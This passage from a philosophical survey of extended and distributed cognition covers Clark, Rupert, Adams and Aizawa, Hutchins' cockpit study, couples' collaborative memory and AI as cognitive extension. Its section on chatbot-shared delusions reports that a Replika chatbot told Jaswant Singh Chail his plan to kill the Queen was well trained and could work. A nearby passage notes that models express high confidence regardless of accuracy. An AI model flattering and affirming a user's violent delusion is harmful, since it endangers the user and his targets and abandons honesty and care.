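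The other objection is that no experiment could meet the condition about change from above. Craver borrowed his idea of an experiment from James Woodward's theory of causation. On this theory, to find out whether X affects Y, we must change X in a way that doesn't also affect Y by some other route. For example, to test whether ice-cream sales cause sunburn, we would need to raise sales without changing the weather, perhaps by cutting the price. If we waited for a hot day instead, the heat could increase both sales and sunburn.

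Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that nothing can play the role of the price cut when X is a whole and Y is one of its parts. Remembering an address consists of what its parts do, so anything that starts someone remembering must act on some of those parts. That makes it like the hot day. We can't first change the remembering and then see whether the change spreads to the hippocampus, just as we can't make scissors cut and then see whether this moves the blades.

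A whole can't cause changes in its own parts anyway. In David Lewis's example, which Craver and colleagues quote, speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaking of its first half. The objection shows that Craver had described the experiments on worms and people badly, but not that anything is wrong with the experiments themselves.

### Attempts to repair the test

Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, proposed that researchers are really looking for what lies between a cause and its effect, and Craver and colleagues adopted a version of this idea. They now treat what the whole does as a process with a beginning and an end. For the worm, the process begins with a touch and ends with a retreat. A component is something that lies causally between the two:

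beginning → what the component does → end

Touching the worm's head is then an ordinary way of causing the nerve cell to fire, and there is no need to act on a whole without touching its parts. To show that something is a component, researchers need four results:

1. When they start the process but block the component, the end changes or doesn't happen.
2. When they stimulate the component directly, the end happens.
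3. When they start the process and the end happens, they can detect the component at work.
4. What the component does in these experiments matches, both in kind and roughly in amount.

The last requirement deals with cases like brushing the worm's head, which makes the cell fire faster. Firing much too fast can kill the cell, but brushing never makes it fire that fast. The requirement also helps with the heart. Remembering may speed up the heart slightly, but stopping the heart, which ends remembering, is a very different change.

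The heart may be a better candidate for a part of fear. Hsueh's mice became more cautious when their hearts beat faster, and fear can affect the heart. But in Nicotra's experiment, people's hearts slowed when they saw the face they associated with a shock. To show that the heart is part of fear, researchers would have to find a change in heart rate that fear both causes and depends on in the same animal.

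The new test no longer requires parthood, which Craver and colleagues regard as an advantage. The notebook now seems to pass, if the process begins with Otto's wish to see the exhibition and ends with his saying "53rd Street". He can't say it if someone hides the notebook, but he can if someone shows him the page. When no one interferes and he tries to answer, he opens the notebook to that same page.

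Several researchers have welcomed the test for reasons like this. According to Baumgartner and Casini, Gillett and colleagues (2022) think it can determine the boundaries of cognition and urge both sides to use it. Smart (2022) uses it to argue that when a person predicts protein structures with a wearable device that produces holograms, the device and the holograms are part of that person's thinking.

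However, the telephone operator passes the test as easily as the notebook. When Otto wants a stranger's number, he calls the operator, who tells him the number, and he says it. He can't say it if the line is dead, but he can if the operator calls him with it before he asks. This is good evidence that the operator is part of the process by which Otto finds out the number, but few people would conclude that Otto remembered it.

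The result depends on which process we choose. If the process is getting the answer, the notebook and the operator both fall between its start and its end. If it runs only from Otto's seeing the page to his speaking, the notebook comes before the start and is only an input. Clark would choose the first process and Rupert the second. We can't learn from the experiments which process is the remembering, so the dispute about parthood has become a dispute about where the process starts.

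### Passing and failing the new test

Baumgartner and Casini have a different objection, that the new test can't rule anything out. Craver and colleagues say that anything that passes is a component, but that some components don't pass. Removing one of a person's kidneys may make no measurable difference to their blood, though both kidneys help to regulate it. The part of a bicycle frame that holds the pedals' axle doesn't change when someone pedals, yet Craver and colleagues count it as a component of the bicycle's motion. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the test is biased towards the extended view, because it could show that a notebook is part of thinking but couldn't show that it isn't.

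The bicycle example creates a further problem. If something can be a component just by staying in place while the process runs, it is hard to exclude gravity, the oxygen in the air, or the heart, which Craver's original account treated as a background condition. The obvious solution is to count only what belongs to the bicycle, or to the person, but that would bring back the requirement that a component be a part.

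Baumgartner and Casini also deny that passing is always enough. Their counterexample is a set of equations, which we can translate into three days in Otto's life.

| | What opens the notebook at the right page | What gets Otto to the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Somebody else left it open | His wish to go, together with the page |
| Tuesday | Only a researcher who shows it to him | The page, whatever he wished |
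| Wednesday | His wish to go | A friend who learns of his wish and takes him |

On Monday, a researcher closes the notebook and Otto stays at home. On Tuesday, the researcher shows him the page and he goes to the museum. On Wednesday, he wants to go, the notebook opens and he arrives. All three experiments succeed with the same page, but Otto's wish never causes the notebook to open and the open notebook then causes him to reach the museum. Researchers can avoid this mistake by keeping conditions the same throughout and blocking other routes, such as the helpful friend. This flaw is in the wording of the test, and it is less serious than the problem of where the process begins.

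Krickel offers another repair in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, but Baumgartner and Casini suspect that it still makes being a part too much like being a cause. Their own theory, **No De-Coupling**, identifies components using the impossibility that undermined Craver's original test. Nothing can change a whole without changing at least one of its components, so if researchers repeatedly try and fail to change the whole while leaving a certain set of parts alone, they have evidence that the set contains the whole's components. The set must also have no unnecessary members, or everything inside the whole would qualify as a component.

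Unlike the 2021 test, this theory can rule things out. It excludes the bicycle part because pedalling harder changes the bicycle's motion without changing that part. But it requires components to be located within the whole, so it can't show whether the notebook is within Otto's remembering.

The prankster who changes the address in Otto's notebook overnight illustrates the difficulty. If the new address has already changed what Otto remembers, the notebook must be a component of his memory, because his brain is exactly as it was. If it has only changed what he will read in the morning, his memory is the same as before and the notebook can be left out. Clark and Rupert disagree about which description is correct, and neither No De-Coupling nor the 2021 test can settle it, because a researcher has to choose a description before applying either of them.

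## What makes a process cognitive

An experiment can show that a telephone operator is part of the process by which Otto finds out a number, but it can't show whether that process counts as remembering. To decide that, we would need to know what makes a process cognitive.

Both sides may need a criterion for what makes a process cognitive. Anyone who thinks Otto's mind includes his notebook has to explain why the two form a thinking system rather than just a man using a notebook. Those who place his mind entirely in his brain have to say how his hippocampus differs from the notebook, other than in location, in a way that makes only the hippocampus part of his mind. Adams and Aizawa ask their opponents for a criterion, but admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as cognitive.

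Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, argues that the debate over extended cognition needs a criterion for what counts as cognitive, because the main arguments against extended cognition all depend on what counts. He is answering the objection that psychologists can perhaps manage without a definition of cognition, since biologists study living things without an agreed definition of life. He seems right about this debate, even if psychology in general doesn't need a criterion. Biologists can study viruses without deciding whether they are alive, unless that is the question they are arguing about.

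A good criterion should count recalling an address as cognitive. It should probably not count a pocket calculator multiplying 37 by 48, since few people think calculators take part in anyone's thinking. People disagree about whether it should count Otto looking up an address in his notebook.

Adams and Aizawa claim only that human thinking in fact takes place entirely in the brain, so the criterion doesn't have to show that minds could never extend. Clark says that he and Chalmers claimed only that minds would extend in easily imaginable circumstances, without any great advance in technology. *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* responds that this claim is much less radical than it sounds, because many functionalists already accept that thinking could take place outside a skull.

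### Content without conventions

The word "dog" means what it does because English speakers use it that way, so philosophers call its content derived. A memory of a dog seems to be about the dog without anyone having agreed that it should be, so its content is **underived**. Adams and Aizawa propose that every cognitive process must involve some underived content. Recalling an address meets this condition. The words "53rd Street" in the notebook and the digits on the calculator's screen seem to fail it, because both depend on conventions. Adams and Aizawa think the shapes in Tetris also fail it, because they are the shapes the player has to turn rather than representations of them.

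Adams and Aizawa also explain why convention can't give brain states their content. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender, because everyone can see which flags are yellow. Nobody can agree on what a group of nerve cells will mean, because we can't yet tell which cells carry which thought. We learn that Jones wants to go to a restaurant by hearing her say so or seeing her look up the address. This is a good reason to think that brain states don't get their content by agreement, but it leaves open how they do get it.

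Clark objects that some thinking uses conventional symbols. Someone might work out whether any doctors are musicians by picturing two overlapping circles, where the overlap stands for people who are both. The overlap has that meaning only by convention, yet picturing the circles is clearly thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention explains what circles on paper mean, but a mental image of them may get its content in another way. Nobody would have the image without the convention, but nobody would picture a car if cars had never been invented, and that doesn't make the content of the car picture conventional.

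Their reply deals with the circles but not with Clark's other example, in which Martians store images of pages they have seen and read them later in their heads. The stored image is a copy of conventional writing, but we would surely count it as part of a Martian's memory even before the Martian read it. Adams and Aizawa could say that the image at least represents how the page looked, which doesn't depend on a convention. But a photograph also shows how a page looked, so Otto could apparently meet the condition by photographing pages instead of copying them out.

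Clark also asks whether the notebook itself has to contain underived content or only the whole process of looking up the address. The whole process does contain it, because Otto's brain does when he reads the entry. The notebook doesn't have to meet the condition alone, just as a part of a thinking system doesn't have to think. But the whole process of using a calculator meets the condition too, because someone who types in a sum and reads the answer also has underived content in their head. The condition therefore treats the notebook and the calculator alike, excluding both if each outside part has to meet it and neither if only the whole process does.

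It is also hard to say where underived content comes from. One suggestion is that a brain state is about whatever reliably causes it. But on a dark night a cow can cause someone to think "horse". On this view, the thought means "horse or cow in the dark", so the person hasn't made a mistake. Fodor answered that cows trigger the thought only because horses do, while horses would trigger it even if cows never did. Others, such as the philosopher Ruth Millikan, appeal to evolution. In their view, the state in a frog's brain that makes it snap at a fly is about flies because catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. Critics ask why it isn't about small dark moving things, since the frog will snap at those too.

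Daniel Dennett doubted that any content is underived. He argued that if natural selection gave brain states their functions, their content comes from that process much as a machine's comes from its designers. Clark's reply to Adams and Aizawa raises the possibility that any symbol means what it does because of how it helps a larger system to act, and perhaps because of its history. The entries in Otto's notebook might then have underived content. Even if Adams and Aizawa are right that thinking requires underived content, we can't be sure that the notebook lacks it until we have a theory of what underived content is.

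### Resemblance to human psychology

Adams and Aizawa add a second condition, that cognitive processes work in the particular ways that psychologists have found in human minds. Rupert's memory experiments are the most detailed evidence that notebooks don't. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, he mentions that much of the data on forgetting fits a simple equation:

share remembered = *a* / *t*ᵇ

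Here *t* is the time since learning in hours, *a* is the share remembered after one hour, and *b* determines how quickly people forget. If *a* is 80% and *b* is 0.5, someone will remember 40% of a list after four hours and 20% after sixteen. Otto, by contrast, keeps all his entries until he loses the notebook and every entry with it.

In a 1969 experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, people remembered word pairs such as "cow" and "ball" better if they had made up the connecting sentence themselves. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Rupert imagines repeating the experiment with notebooks, in which the experimenter writes each pair with either the participant's own sentence or one the experimenter made up. Participants may look at their notebooks during the test, so they should find "cow" and answer "ball" equally well with either kind of sentence. If the notebook were so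 cluttered that people found their own sentences more easily, they could remove the advantage by writing every pair on one page. People can't remove the generation effect from their own memories this way, nor can they remove interference between old and new associations.

This criterion clearly includes recall and excludes the notebook and the calculator. People take longer to work out 7 × 8 than 2 × 3, for example, but a calculator answers both with no noticeable delay.

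But as Piredda objects, the criterion would also exclude minds that work differently from ours. Short-term memory, for example, holds between five and seven letters in most people. Adams and Aizawa think such findings should guide us in deciding what memory is, though they don't insist that every short-term memory must have this limit. Yet K.F., whose limit was one or two digits, still had a short-term memory, which neurologists described as impaired.

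Rupert could require only a broad resemblance to human memory, but then he would have to say which features matter. Clark suspects that processes inside the head differ from one another as much as they differ from those that use outside objects. Conscious seeing, for example, may work very differently from the vision that guides a person's hand towards a cup. Adams and Aizawa answer that the brain has a limited range of mechanisms, whereas people can make tools that use any material and work on any principle. They argue that no science could therefore find laws that cover brains, string and DVD players.

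They are probably right about tools in general, but the case for Otto's notebook doesn't require a science of all tools. Clark draws a comparison with the study of home audio, which covers many kinds of equipment and effects because they all contribute to good sound. He also mentions research on how people work with computers, which has long studied the person and the computer together. But such research can be useful without showing that the computer is part of anyone's mind. Rupert thinks psychologists often need to keep people and their tools apart. To explain how people follow a long conversation, for example, it matters that they can remember what was said without leafing through a notebook before each reply.

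### Martians and unread books

The philosopher Mark Sprevak used the possibility of minds unlike ours to argue against functionalism itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Creatures built very differently from us, such as Martians, could have minds.
2. So functionalists have to describe mental states loosely enough to include Martians, which means leaving out the peculiarities of human psychology.
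3. On such a loose description, things outside the head can also do the job of a mental state, and functionalists can't exclude them for being outside.
4. If so, people have huge numbers of beliefs and mental processes that they have never used.
5. They obviously don't, so functionalism is false.

The fourth step can be defended against the objection that most books lack the features Clark and Chalmers listed for Otto's notebook. We can imagine Martians whose memories also lack those features. A Martian might hatch with knowledge that it had never consciously accepted, and go for years without using most of it. If we would still say that the Martian believed these things, then neither past acceptance nor regular use is necessary for belief. Someone who owns an encyclopaedia they have never opened would then already believe what is in it. Someone whose calculator can find square roots would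 have a mental process for finding them, even if they had never pressed the button.

Sprevak gives up functionalism. Clark keeps it but rejects the fourth step, because he thinks a person must regularly use and trust a resource for it to count as part of their mind. Rupert rejects the second step, because he thinks functionalists should take their descriptions of mental states, including any peculiarities, from the best available psychology. He adds that our everyday idea of memory doesn't support counting Otto's notebook as memory either. It makes no sense to say "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach", but if Otto's memories are in his notebook, he sees them whenever he reads it.

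In an essay in *Zygon*, Rowlands describes this dispute as close to a stalemate. Rupert assumes that mental states need a detailed description, while those who defend the argument for Otto's notebook assume that they need only a loose one.

Functionalists may be able to avoid the conclusion that minds are extended. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* distinguishes what it takes to be a mental state of any kind from what it takes to be a belief. Human beliefs might have to be related in certain ways to other human states, such as consciousness and deliberate judgement, while Martians have a different set of states with their own relations to one another. An entry in a human's notebook might then lack the relations that a human belief needs, and it has none to a Martian's states. *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* also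 denies that everyday functionalism leads to extended minds, and finds the same flaw in Clark's and Sprevak's arguments.

Weiskopf's point about updating shows how this could work. Unlike notebook entries, beliefs normally adjust when a person learns something new. A Martian whose stored information never adjusted to anything it learned would hardly seem to have beliefs, so this adjustment isn't a quirk of human memory like the generation effect. A functionalist could therefore require it, which would exclude Otto's entries and the unopened encyclopaedia without excluding Martians. The requirement would still allow some extended minds, since someone might build a notebook that updated itself.

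### Rowlands's four conditions

Rowlands starts from processes that psychologists already consider cognitive. His model is David Marr's theory of vision, in which the brain turns the pattern of light on the retina into a rough sketch of edges and textures, and then into a fuller description of surfaces and their depth. Each stage provides information that the one before it did not. Rowlands generalises from this to four conditions, and says that any process that meets them all is cognitive:

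1. It processes information, by transforming things that carry it.
2. Its proper function is to give the person, or later stages of processing, information that wasn't available before. (A proper function is what something is supposed to do, given its history, even if it sometimes fails.)
3. It does this by producing a state in the person that represents something.
4. It belongs to that person.

Rowlands assumes that the state in the third condition has underived content, so that Adams and Aizawa can't object that he has left out that requirement.

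| Condition | Recalling an address | Looking it up in a notebook | Multiplication inside a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has the function of making new information available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Produces a state that represents something | Yes | Yes, when Otto reads the entry | Yes, when the user reads the answer |
| Belongs to the person | Yes | Yes, if it is suitably integrated with the rest of Otto's thinking | No, according to Rowlands |

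The middle column is about looking up the address, not the entry itself. Rowlands thinks that using a sentence in a notebook can be part of remembering, but he doesn't think the sentence can be a belief. His own example is a Peruvian official who records information by tying knots in a cord. The official has to remember the code but not each message, because reading the knots makes the message available again.

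The first three conditions are too broad. A telescope meets them by turning one mirror image into another and enabling an astronomer to see Saturn's rings, but nobody thinks its internal processes are cognitive. Only the fourth condition, that the process belongs to someone, excludes the telescope and the calculator, so Rowlands needs to explain what that means.

Rowlands argues that a process belongs to someone if it is integrated in the right way with the rest of what goes on in them, even if it happens outside their body. If a man's gut produced too few enzymes, surgeons might route it through a machine that adds them, or through another person's body, and then back into his own. The digestion would still be his, because it would break down his food and give him energy. For thinking, Rowlands suspects that the right integration is ultimately with the person's conscious life, but he leaves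 the details for later work. He argues that his opponents need an account of ownership just as much as he does.

The example shows that a person's digestion could take place partly outside their body, but not that the machine would be part of the digestion. Rowlands himself describes the machine as an external aid, and someone who thinks Otto's notebook is an aid could say the same about it. It is also unclear why the calculator fails. An accountant who uses one all day relies on it at least as much as Otto relies on his notebook. Without an account of integration, we can't say why looking up an address might belong to Otto while the multiplication doesn't belong to the accountant.

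### Libraries and the internet

Critics of the extended mind often worry that if a notebook can be part of someone's mind, so can whole libraries and the internet. Clark thinks the conditions he and Chalmers proposed prevent this. They exclude a book in his home library and a phone that can search Google, because people don't automatically believe what they find there.

Rupert's telephone operator was a problem for these conditions because Otto believes whatever number the operator gives him. Clark has also suggested that the resource must be personally tailored to its user. Rupert replies that if Otto were a king, he could order his subjects to compile a telephone directory just for him, and he still wouldn't know the numbers in it. Someone could also use a single keystroke to have a program collect an enormous database to their specifications. Clark could exclude these cases by requiring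 that the person has already understood the information, but that understanding happens in the person's head, which again gives the inside of the head a special status.

Rowlands's version avoids the most serious form of this worry, since on his view unread pages aren't mental states. A student who looks up a date in an encyclopaedia may be thinking with the help of its pages, but she didn't believe the date before she found it. This is much less strange than saying that she already believed everything in the library. The worry is therefore more serious for the claim that beliefs extend than for the claim that cognitive processes do.

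### Generative AI

Generative AI is a harder example than a library because it can produce new sentences and adapt them to its user. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that humans naturally build thinking systems that combine their brains with other resources, and that we should see collaboration with AI this way. On this view, an AI system could become part of how someone thinks, as Otto's notebook did.

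Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a language model used well fails the condition of automatic endorsement. Otto believes his notebook without checking it, but people should check what a language model tells them, because earlier tests found that models tended to express high confidence whether or not they were right. A model used this way is therefore "consulted, not extended". Margondai and colleagues prefer to call such systems "AI extenders", a term from earlier work that doesn't require automatic trust.

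However, Clark and Chalmers's condition requires only that people accept the information automatically, whether or not they should. According to Margondai and colleagues, teams of people and AI most often go wrong because people accept the AI's output too readily. Only a careless user would then meet the condition, and so would have a more extended mind than a careful one. This odd result may be a problem with the condition rather than a reason to exclude AI. People sometimes check their own memories too, for example by going back to see whether they locked the door. Trust also isn't enough to make a tool part of the mind, since most people accept a calculator's answers without question.

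The answer may also depend on what the AI is doing. An assistant that retrieves a user's own notes is like Otto's notebook, while one that answers a question about something the user never knew is more like the telephone operator. Neither comparison fits well when an AI suggests the next sentence of an email and the writer accepts it. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes the word "midtended" for creative work that falls between what a person directs from within and what an extended process contributes.

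Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, makes the case for extension without relying on automatic trust. Zhao proposes that an AI system becomes part of someone's cognition when it meets three criteria:

- **Adaptation in both directions:** the system learns how this particular person makes decisions, and the person comes to depend on this particular system, so that losing it harms their performance more than switching between equivalent tools would. Zhao suggests that this should last at least six months.
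- **Functional equivalence:** other people can't tell the system's work from the person's own, even on new kinds of problem.
- **Causal coupling:** the system affects what the person does, and what the person does affects the system.

In early 2026, thousands of developers began publishing files of instructions for making an AI agent imitate someone, for example by writing like a colleague. Zhao thinks most of these files don't meet the criteria, because they are fixed descriptions that don't adapt. The criteria also exclude a pocket calculator, which works the same way for everyone. They would probably exclude Otto's notebook too, because it can't learn how he makes decisions.

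Zhao's argument openly depends on functionalism, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that doing the same job isn't enough. The criteria may also be too broad. A secretary who has worked for the same manager for ten years may know how the manager makes decisions and write letters that nobody can tell from the manager's own. The manager may also rely on this secretary in particular. Few people would say that the secretary is part of the manager's mind, though they might say that the two think together.

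## Thinking spread across groups and instruments

Like the manager and the secretary, the naval navigators Edwin Hutchins studied produced together what none of them produced alone. Near land, they had to work out their ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors each sighted a landmark through a telescopic device and telephoned its direction to a third, who wrote it in a log. A fourth drew a line on the chart for each landmark, and the ship was where the lines crossed. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Blomberg quotes Hutchins's comment that each step is trivial for the person doing it, but the steps in the right order compute the ship's position.

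Hutchins described the team the way psychologists describe a single mind, by asking what information it contains and how that information changes as it moves around. A team is in one way easier to study than a person, because a researcher can look at the chart and listen to the telephone but has to infer what is in someone's head.

### How pilots keep track of landing speeds

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applies the method to the MD-80, an airliner with two pilots. Its wings are shaped for fast flight and don't provide enough lift at low speeds. As the plane slows to land, the pilots enlarge the wings in stages by extending slats at the front and flaps at the back. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. If the pilots extend the slats too late, the plane may stall, suddenly losing lift. If they extend them too early, the rushing air strains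 the slats.

The pilots therefore need several numbers that differ from flight to flight. One pilot flies the plane while the other handles the radio, checklists and levers. The table follows the speeds through a typical landing, using the figures in Hutchins's illustrations. The first three steps happen about half an hour before landing, when the pilots are not very busy.

| What happens | Who does it | Where the information is now |
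|---|---|---|
| Read the plane's weight (121,600 pounds) and find the card for 122,000 pounds | The pilot not flying | On the card, which stays in view |
| Read the speeds aloud and repeat them back | Both pilots | In their spoken words, for a moment |
| Slide markers to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots on the edge of each airspeed dial | Each pilot, on their own dial | On the two dials |
| Call for the slats as the needle nears the marker at 227 | The pilot flying | In the spoken name of the setting |
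| Move the lever to the label with that name | The pilot not flying | In the position of the lever and the slats |

Neither pilot has to know which speeds go with which weight, because each card has both printed on it. Once the markers are in place, the pilots don't have to remember the speeds or even read them, since they can see the needle approaching a marker. They do have to remember a speed for the few seconds it takes to set a marker, and to know which wing setting each marker stands for.

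An orange marker on the airspeed dial shows the target speed for the final approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points to any part of it, the plane is within five knots of the target. The pilot not flying can see this without subtracting, and calls out larger differences so that the other pilot can watch other things. The engineers chose the width to make the marker easy to find without hiding more than one large tick on the dial, and had not planned this use.

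Hutchins objects to the usual description of such markers as memory aids. He argues that they let pilots do something easier than remembering, without improving the pilots' memories. He considers the markers "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds".

His account draws on airline manuals, simulator recordings, and more than 100 flights that he observed from the cockpit. But he describes a typical landing, not a particular one, and he didn't measure what the pilots remembered. Experienced pilots may know the usual speeds well enough to notice a wrong one. To find out, researchers could cover the card and the dials in a simulator and ask the pilots for the speeds.

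### What follows about groups

Hutchins's work might seem to support any of these claims:

- **Unit of study:** we can best explain the landing by studying the pilots and their instruments as one system.
- **Group mental states:** the crew has memories or other mental states of its own.
- **Extension into others:** one pilot's mind has parts in the other pilot.

Blomberg points out that several minds, each confined to its own brain, could form a larger system worth studying as a whole. The claim about the unit of study therefore doesn't imply either of the other claims.

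It is also the claim that the cockpit study supports best. Suppose a pilot picks the card for 112,000 pounds by mistake. Both pilots will set their markers to the same wrong speeds and will find nothing wrong when they compare the dials with each other and with the card. They can catch the error by comparing the weight on the card with the weight on the fuel panel. A psychologist who tested each pilot's memory separately could not predict which errors the crew would catch. However, in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) writes that the distributed perspective "makes no empirical claims". The cockpit study shows that this perspective is useful, which supporters of the embedded view can accept.

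According to Blomberg, Hutchins also attributed perception, memory and even a bias towards confirming its own expectations to the ship's team, and denied that he was speaking metaphorically. Rupert (2011), in *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds*, discusses an objection based on Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things than we need. If what the pilots know, say and do already explains the landing, we don't need to add a memory that belongs to the crew. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, argues similarly that when we say a group solved a problem, we imply only that several people brought about the solution, even if none of them could have solved it alone.

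A defender of group minds could answer that people have memories even though nerve cells explain what they do. But we have other reasons to say that people remember things. A pilot who remembers the number 128 can mention it at dinner or use it to plan another flight, whereas the marker at 128 affects only this landing unless somebody reads it. The crew may also break up after the flight. *Group cognition*, a handbook chapter, mentions the related worry that group cognition is often intermittent and short-lived.

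Szanto, a philosopher who defends group minds, agrees with Rupert that a group can't have mental states unless it has a mind. On their view, a crew can remember its speeds as a person does only if the crew has a mind, which is a large claim. The philosopher Ronald Giere suggested more modestly that the ship's team is a cognitive system simply because it produces knowledge of the ship's position, while the knowledge itself is in the head of the sailor who draws the lines.

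Blomberg tentatively proposes that a group might count as an agent if it processed information in a form that none of its members used as information. The cockpit doesn't seem to meet this condition, because the pilots can read the card, dials and labels, and understand each other's words.

Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mental state could be partly made up of another's. The cockpit is a poor example of this by their own standards, because airlines train pilots to check each other's settings, whereas Otto accepts the information in his notebook without checking it. Hutchins instead draws boundaries where the flow of information drops sharply. Blomberg objects that this would divide the ship's team, because the telephone line between its members carried little more than the names of landmarks and their directions.

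### Tools that work differently from brains

The parity principle compares an outside process with one we can imagine in the head. Hutchins's markers suggest another approach, because they are useful for the ways they differ from human memory, such as staying at 227 knots however busy the pilots are.

The philosophers John Sutton and Richard Menary base their case for extended cognition on **complementarity**, the idea that brains and outside resources have different strengths and can do together what neither could do alone. Sutton writes that the outside parts "need not mimic or replicate the formats, dynamics, or functions" of the inner ones. Menary emphasises the skills people learn for using outside resources, such as manipulating written numbers according to rules, which change what a person can work out.

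*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes an example from Evelyn Tribble's research on Shakespeare's Globe theatre. Actors there had to keep an enormous number of parts ready. Props, written plot outlines and the layout of the stage helped them remember what to do next. Sutton thinks that actor and stage could form a single system for remembering, even though a stage door is nothing like a memory in the brain.

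This argument avoids an objection that the philosopher Gerard O'Brien made to Clark in 1998. O'Brien thought the brain stores information in networks that let people apply what they know to new cases and that fail gradually when damaged. A notebook does neither, and the information on a torn-out page is lost all at once. Clark answered that the outer part doesn't have to work like the inner one, and called the argument based on their differences the "more interesting and plausible" one.

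Wheeler argues in *Breaking the Waves* that complementarity alone can't establish extended cognition. When someone does long multiplication on paper, for example, the brain might be good at recognising familiar patterns, such as 7 × 8, while the paper keeps the digits in their columns. The embedded and extended views can both accept this division of labour. Wheeler thinks we should keep the brain-bound view until something counts against it, because that view has a long record of success in cognitive science.

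Even if one rejects Wheeler's starting point and treats neither view as the default, complementarity would not favor one over the other. It is a good reply to critics who say that a notebook is too unlike a brain to be part of a mind, but it gives no positive reason to think that the notebook is part of one.

Wheeler also argues that adding parity would not help if common sense decides what counts as cognitive, as Clark proposes. If Darwin were alive and someone stole the notebook containing his sketch of the tree of life, people might be outraged, but not because they thought part of his mind was missing.

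Wheeler concludes that the argument needs a criterion for what makes a process cognitive. He takes an example of one from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1976 that a suitably organised system for combining symbols by rules is enough for intelligence. They were thinking of what happens inside the head, but a person and a page of sums might together form such a system. If so, and if the proposal is right about mathematical reasoning, the page is part of the reasoning. Wheeler doesn't claim that the proposal is true. Anyone who adopts it has to explain why a pocket calculator, which also manipulates symbols by rules, isn't thinking by itself.

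### Couples who remember together

Two people nearly always recall more than one, so psychologists compare what a group recalls with the combined lists of the same number of people working alone. If a woman names France and Spain and her husband separately names Spain and Italy, their pooled score is three, since Spain counts only once. Pairs and larger groups in the laboratory usually recall less than the pooled score, an effect called collaborative inhibition. *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups* attributes much of it to people disrupting how others in the group search their memories. For example, someone recalling the animals on a list may lose their place when their partner calls out a fruit.

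Long-married couples might be better at this. In *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples*, Barnier, Harris and colleagues (2018) tested 39 healthy Australian couples aged 68 to 90, married for 49 years on average. Husband and wife first did three tasks in separate rooms, then did them together a week later. The tasks were to learn 24 words read aloud, list the countries of Europe, and give the full names of mutual friends.

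| Average number recalled | One person alone | Pooled score | Couple together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, first attempt | 8.8 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Words, fourth attempt | 15.2 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| European countries | 19.2 | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| Mutual friends | 18.8 | 30.9 | 47.6 |

On the first attempt at the words, couples working together did worse than their pooled individual scores, as strangers usually do. By the fourth attempt the difference had disappeared. Couples did better together at naming countries and much better at naming friends.

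The design may exaggerate these benefits. Each person had two minutes alone to name countries or friends, while couples had four minutes together. This kept the total speaking time equal but gave each partner twice as long to think. Everyone had also practised naming countries and friends a week earlier, whereas the words were new each time. A fairer comparison would give each person four minutes alone and have half of the couples start together.

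Some of the benefit may still be real. Couples who organised their search, for example by saying "Let's start with our church friends", tended to gain more when naming friends. About two years later, 32 of the couples repeated the joint tasks with similar results, and those who had gained most from working together the first time tended to gain most again. But the researchers calculated both gains from the same solo session, so a couple who did unusually badly in that session would seem to benefit both times.

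Remembering together can also make people forget. *Couples share a unique form of contagious forgetting, new research suggests*, a PsyPost report, describes an experiment in which one partner's recall led the listening partner to forget some things. The more closely activity in the front of the partners' brains matched, the more the listener forgot. The match accounted for only about 10% of the variation in forgetting, and this correlation doesn't show that the matching activity caused the forgetting.

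Some psychologists regard couples as a single memory system. *Ageing Together* describes the theory of transactive memory, which holds that people who live or work together share the work of learning, storing and recalling things. The experiments support studying couples as well as individuals, since a couple's joint score can be higher or lower than their separate scores would predict. But they don't show that a wife's memory is partly in her husband. If he mentions a church and she then thinks of a name, he may only have prompted a memory that was already in her brain.

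### Delusions shared with a chatbot

People who remember together also reassure each other that their memories are accurate. Osler argues that a chatbot can do this too, and so help sustain a delusion. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks telling Sarai, a Replika companion chatbot, about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin of the Sith, the villains of the *Star Wars* films. The chatbot told him that he was "well trained" and that his plan could work, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

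Osler calls this a distributed delusion, one that arises from the exchange between a person and an AI system. The system may introduce a falsehood, such as an invented detail about someone's past, or it may affirm and elaborate on what the person already believes, as happened with Chail. Osler thinks chatbots are unusual because people use them as tools for thinking but also experience them as something like another person, whose agreement seems to confirm a belief.

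A pilot in the cockpit can check the speeds against the fuel panel, which doesn't depend on what the other pilot believes. Sarai's agreement gave Chail no such independent check, because the chatbot was responding to his own account of himself.

It is less clear that the delusion was partly in the chatbot. A friend who encouraged Chail would share responsibility for what he did, but we wouldn't usually call the friend part of his mind. Osler treats distribution as a matter of degree, depending on factors such as how much someone trusts a resource and how closely it is tailored to them. On this view, Chail's thinking could be more widely distributed than that of someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. A supporter of the brain-bound view would say instead that the chatbot influenced Chail more.

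## External aids and familiar surroundings after brain damage

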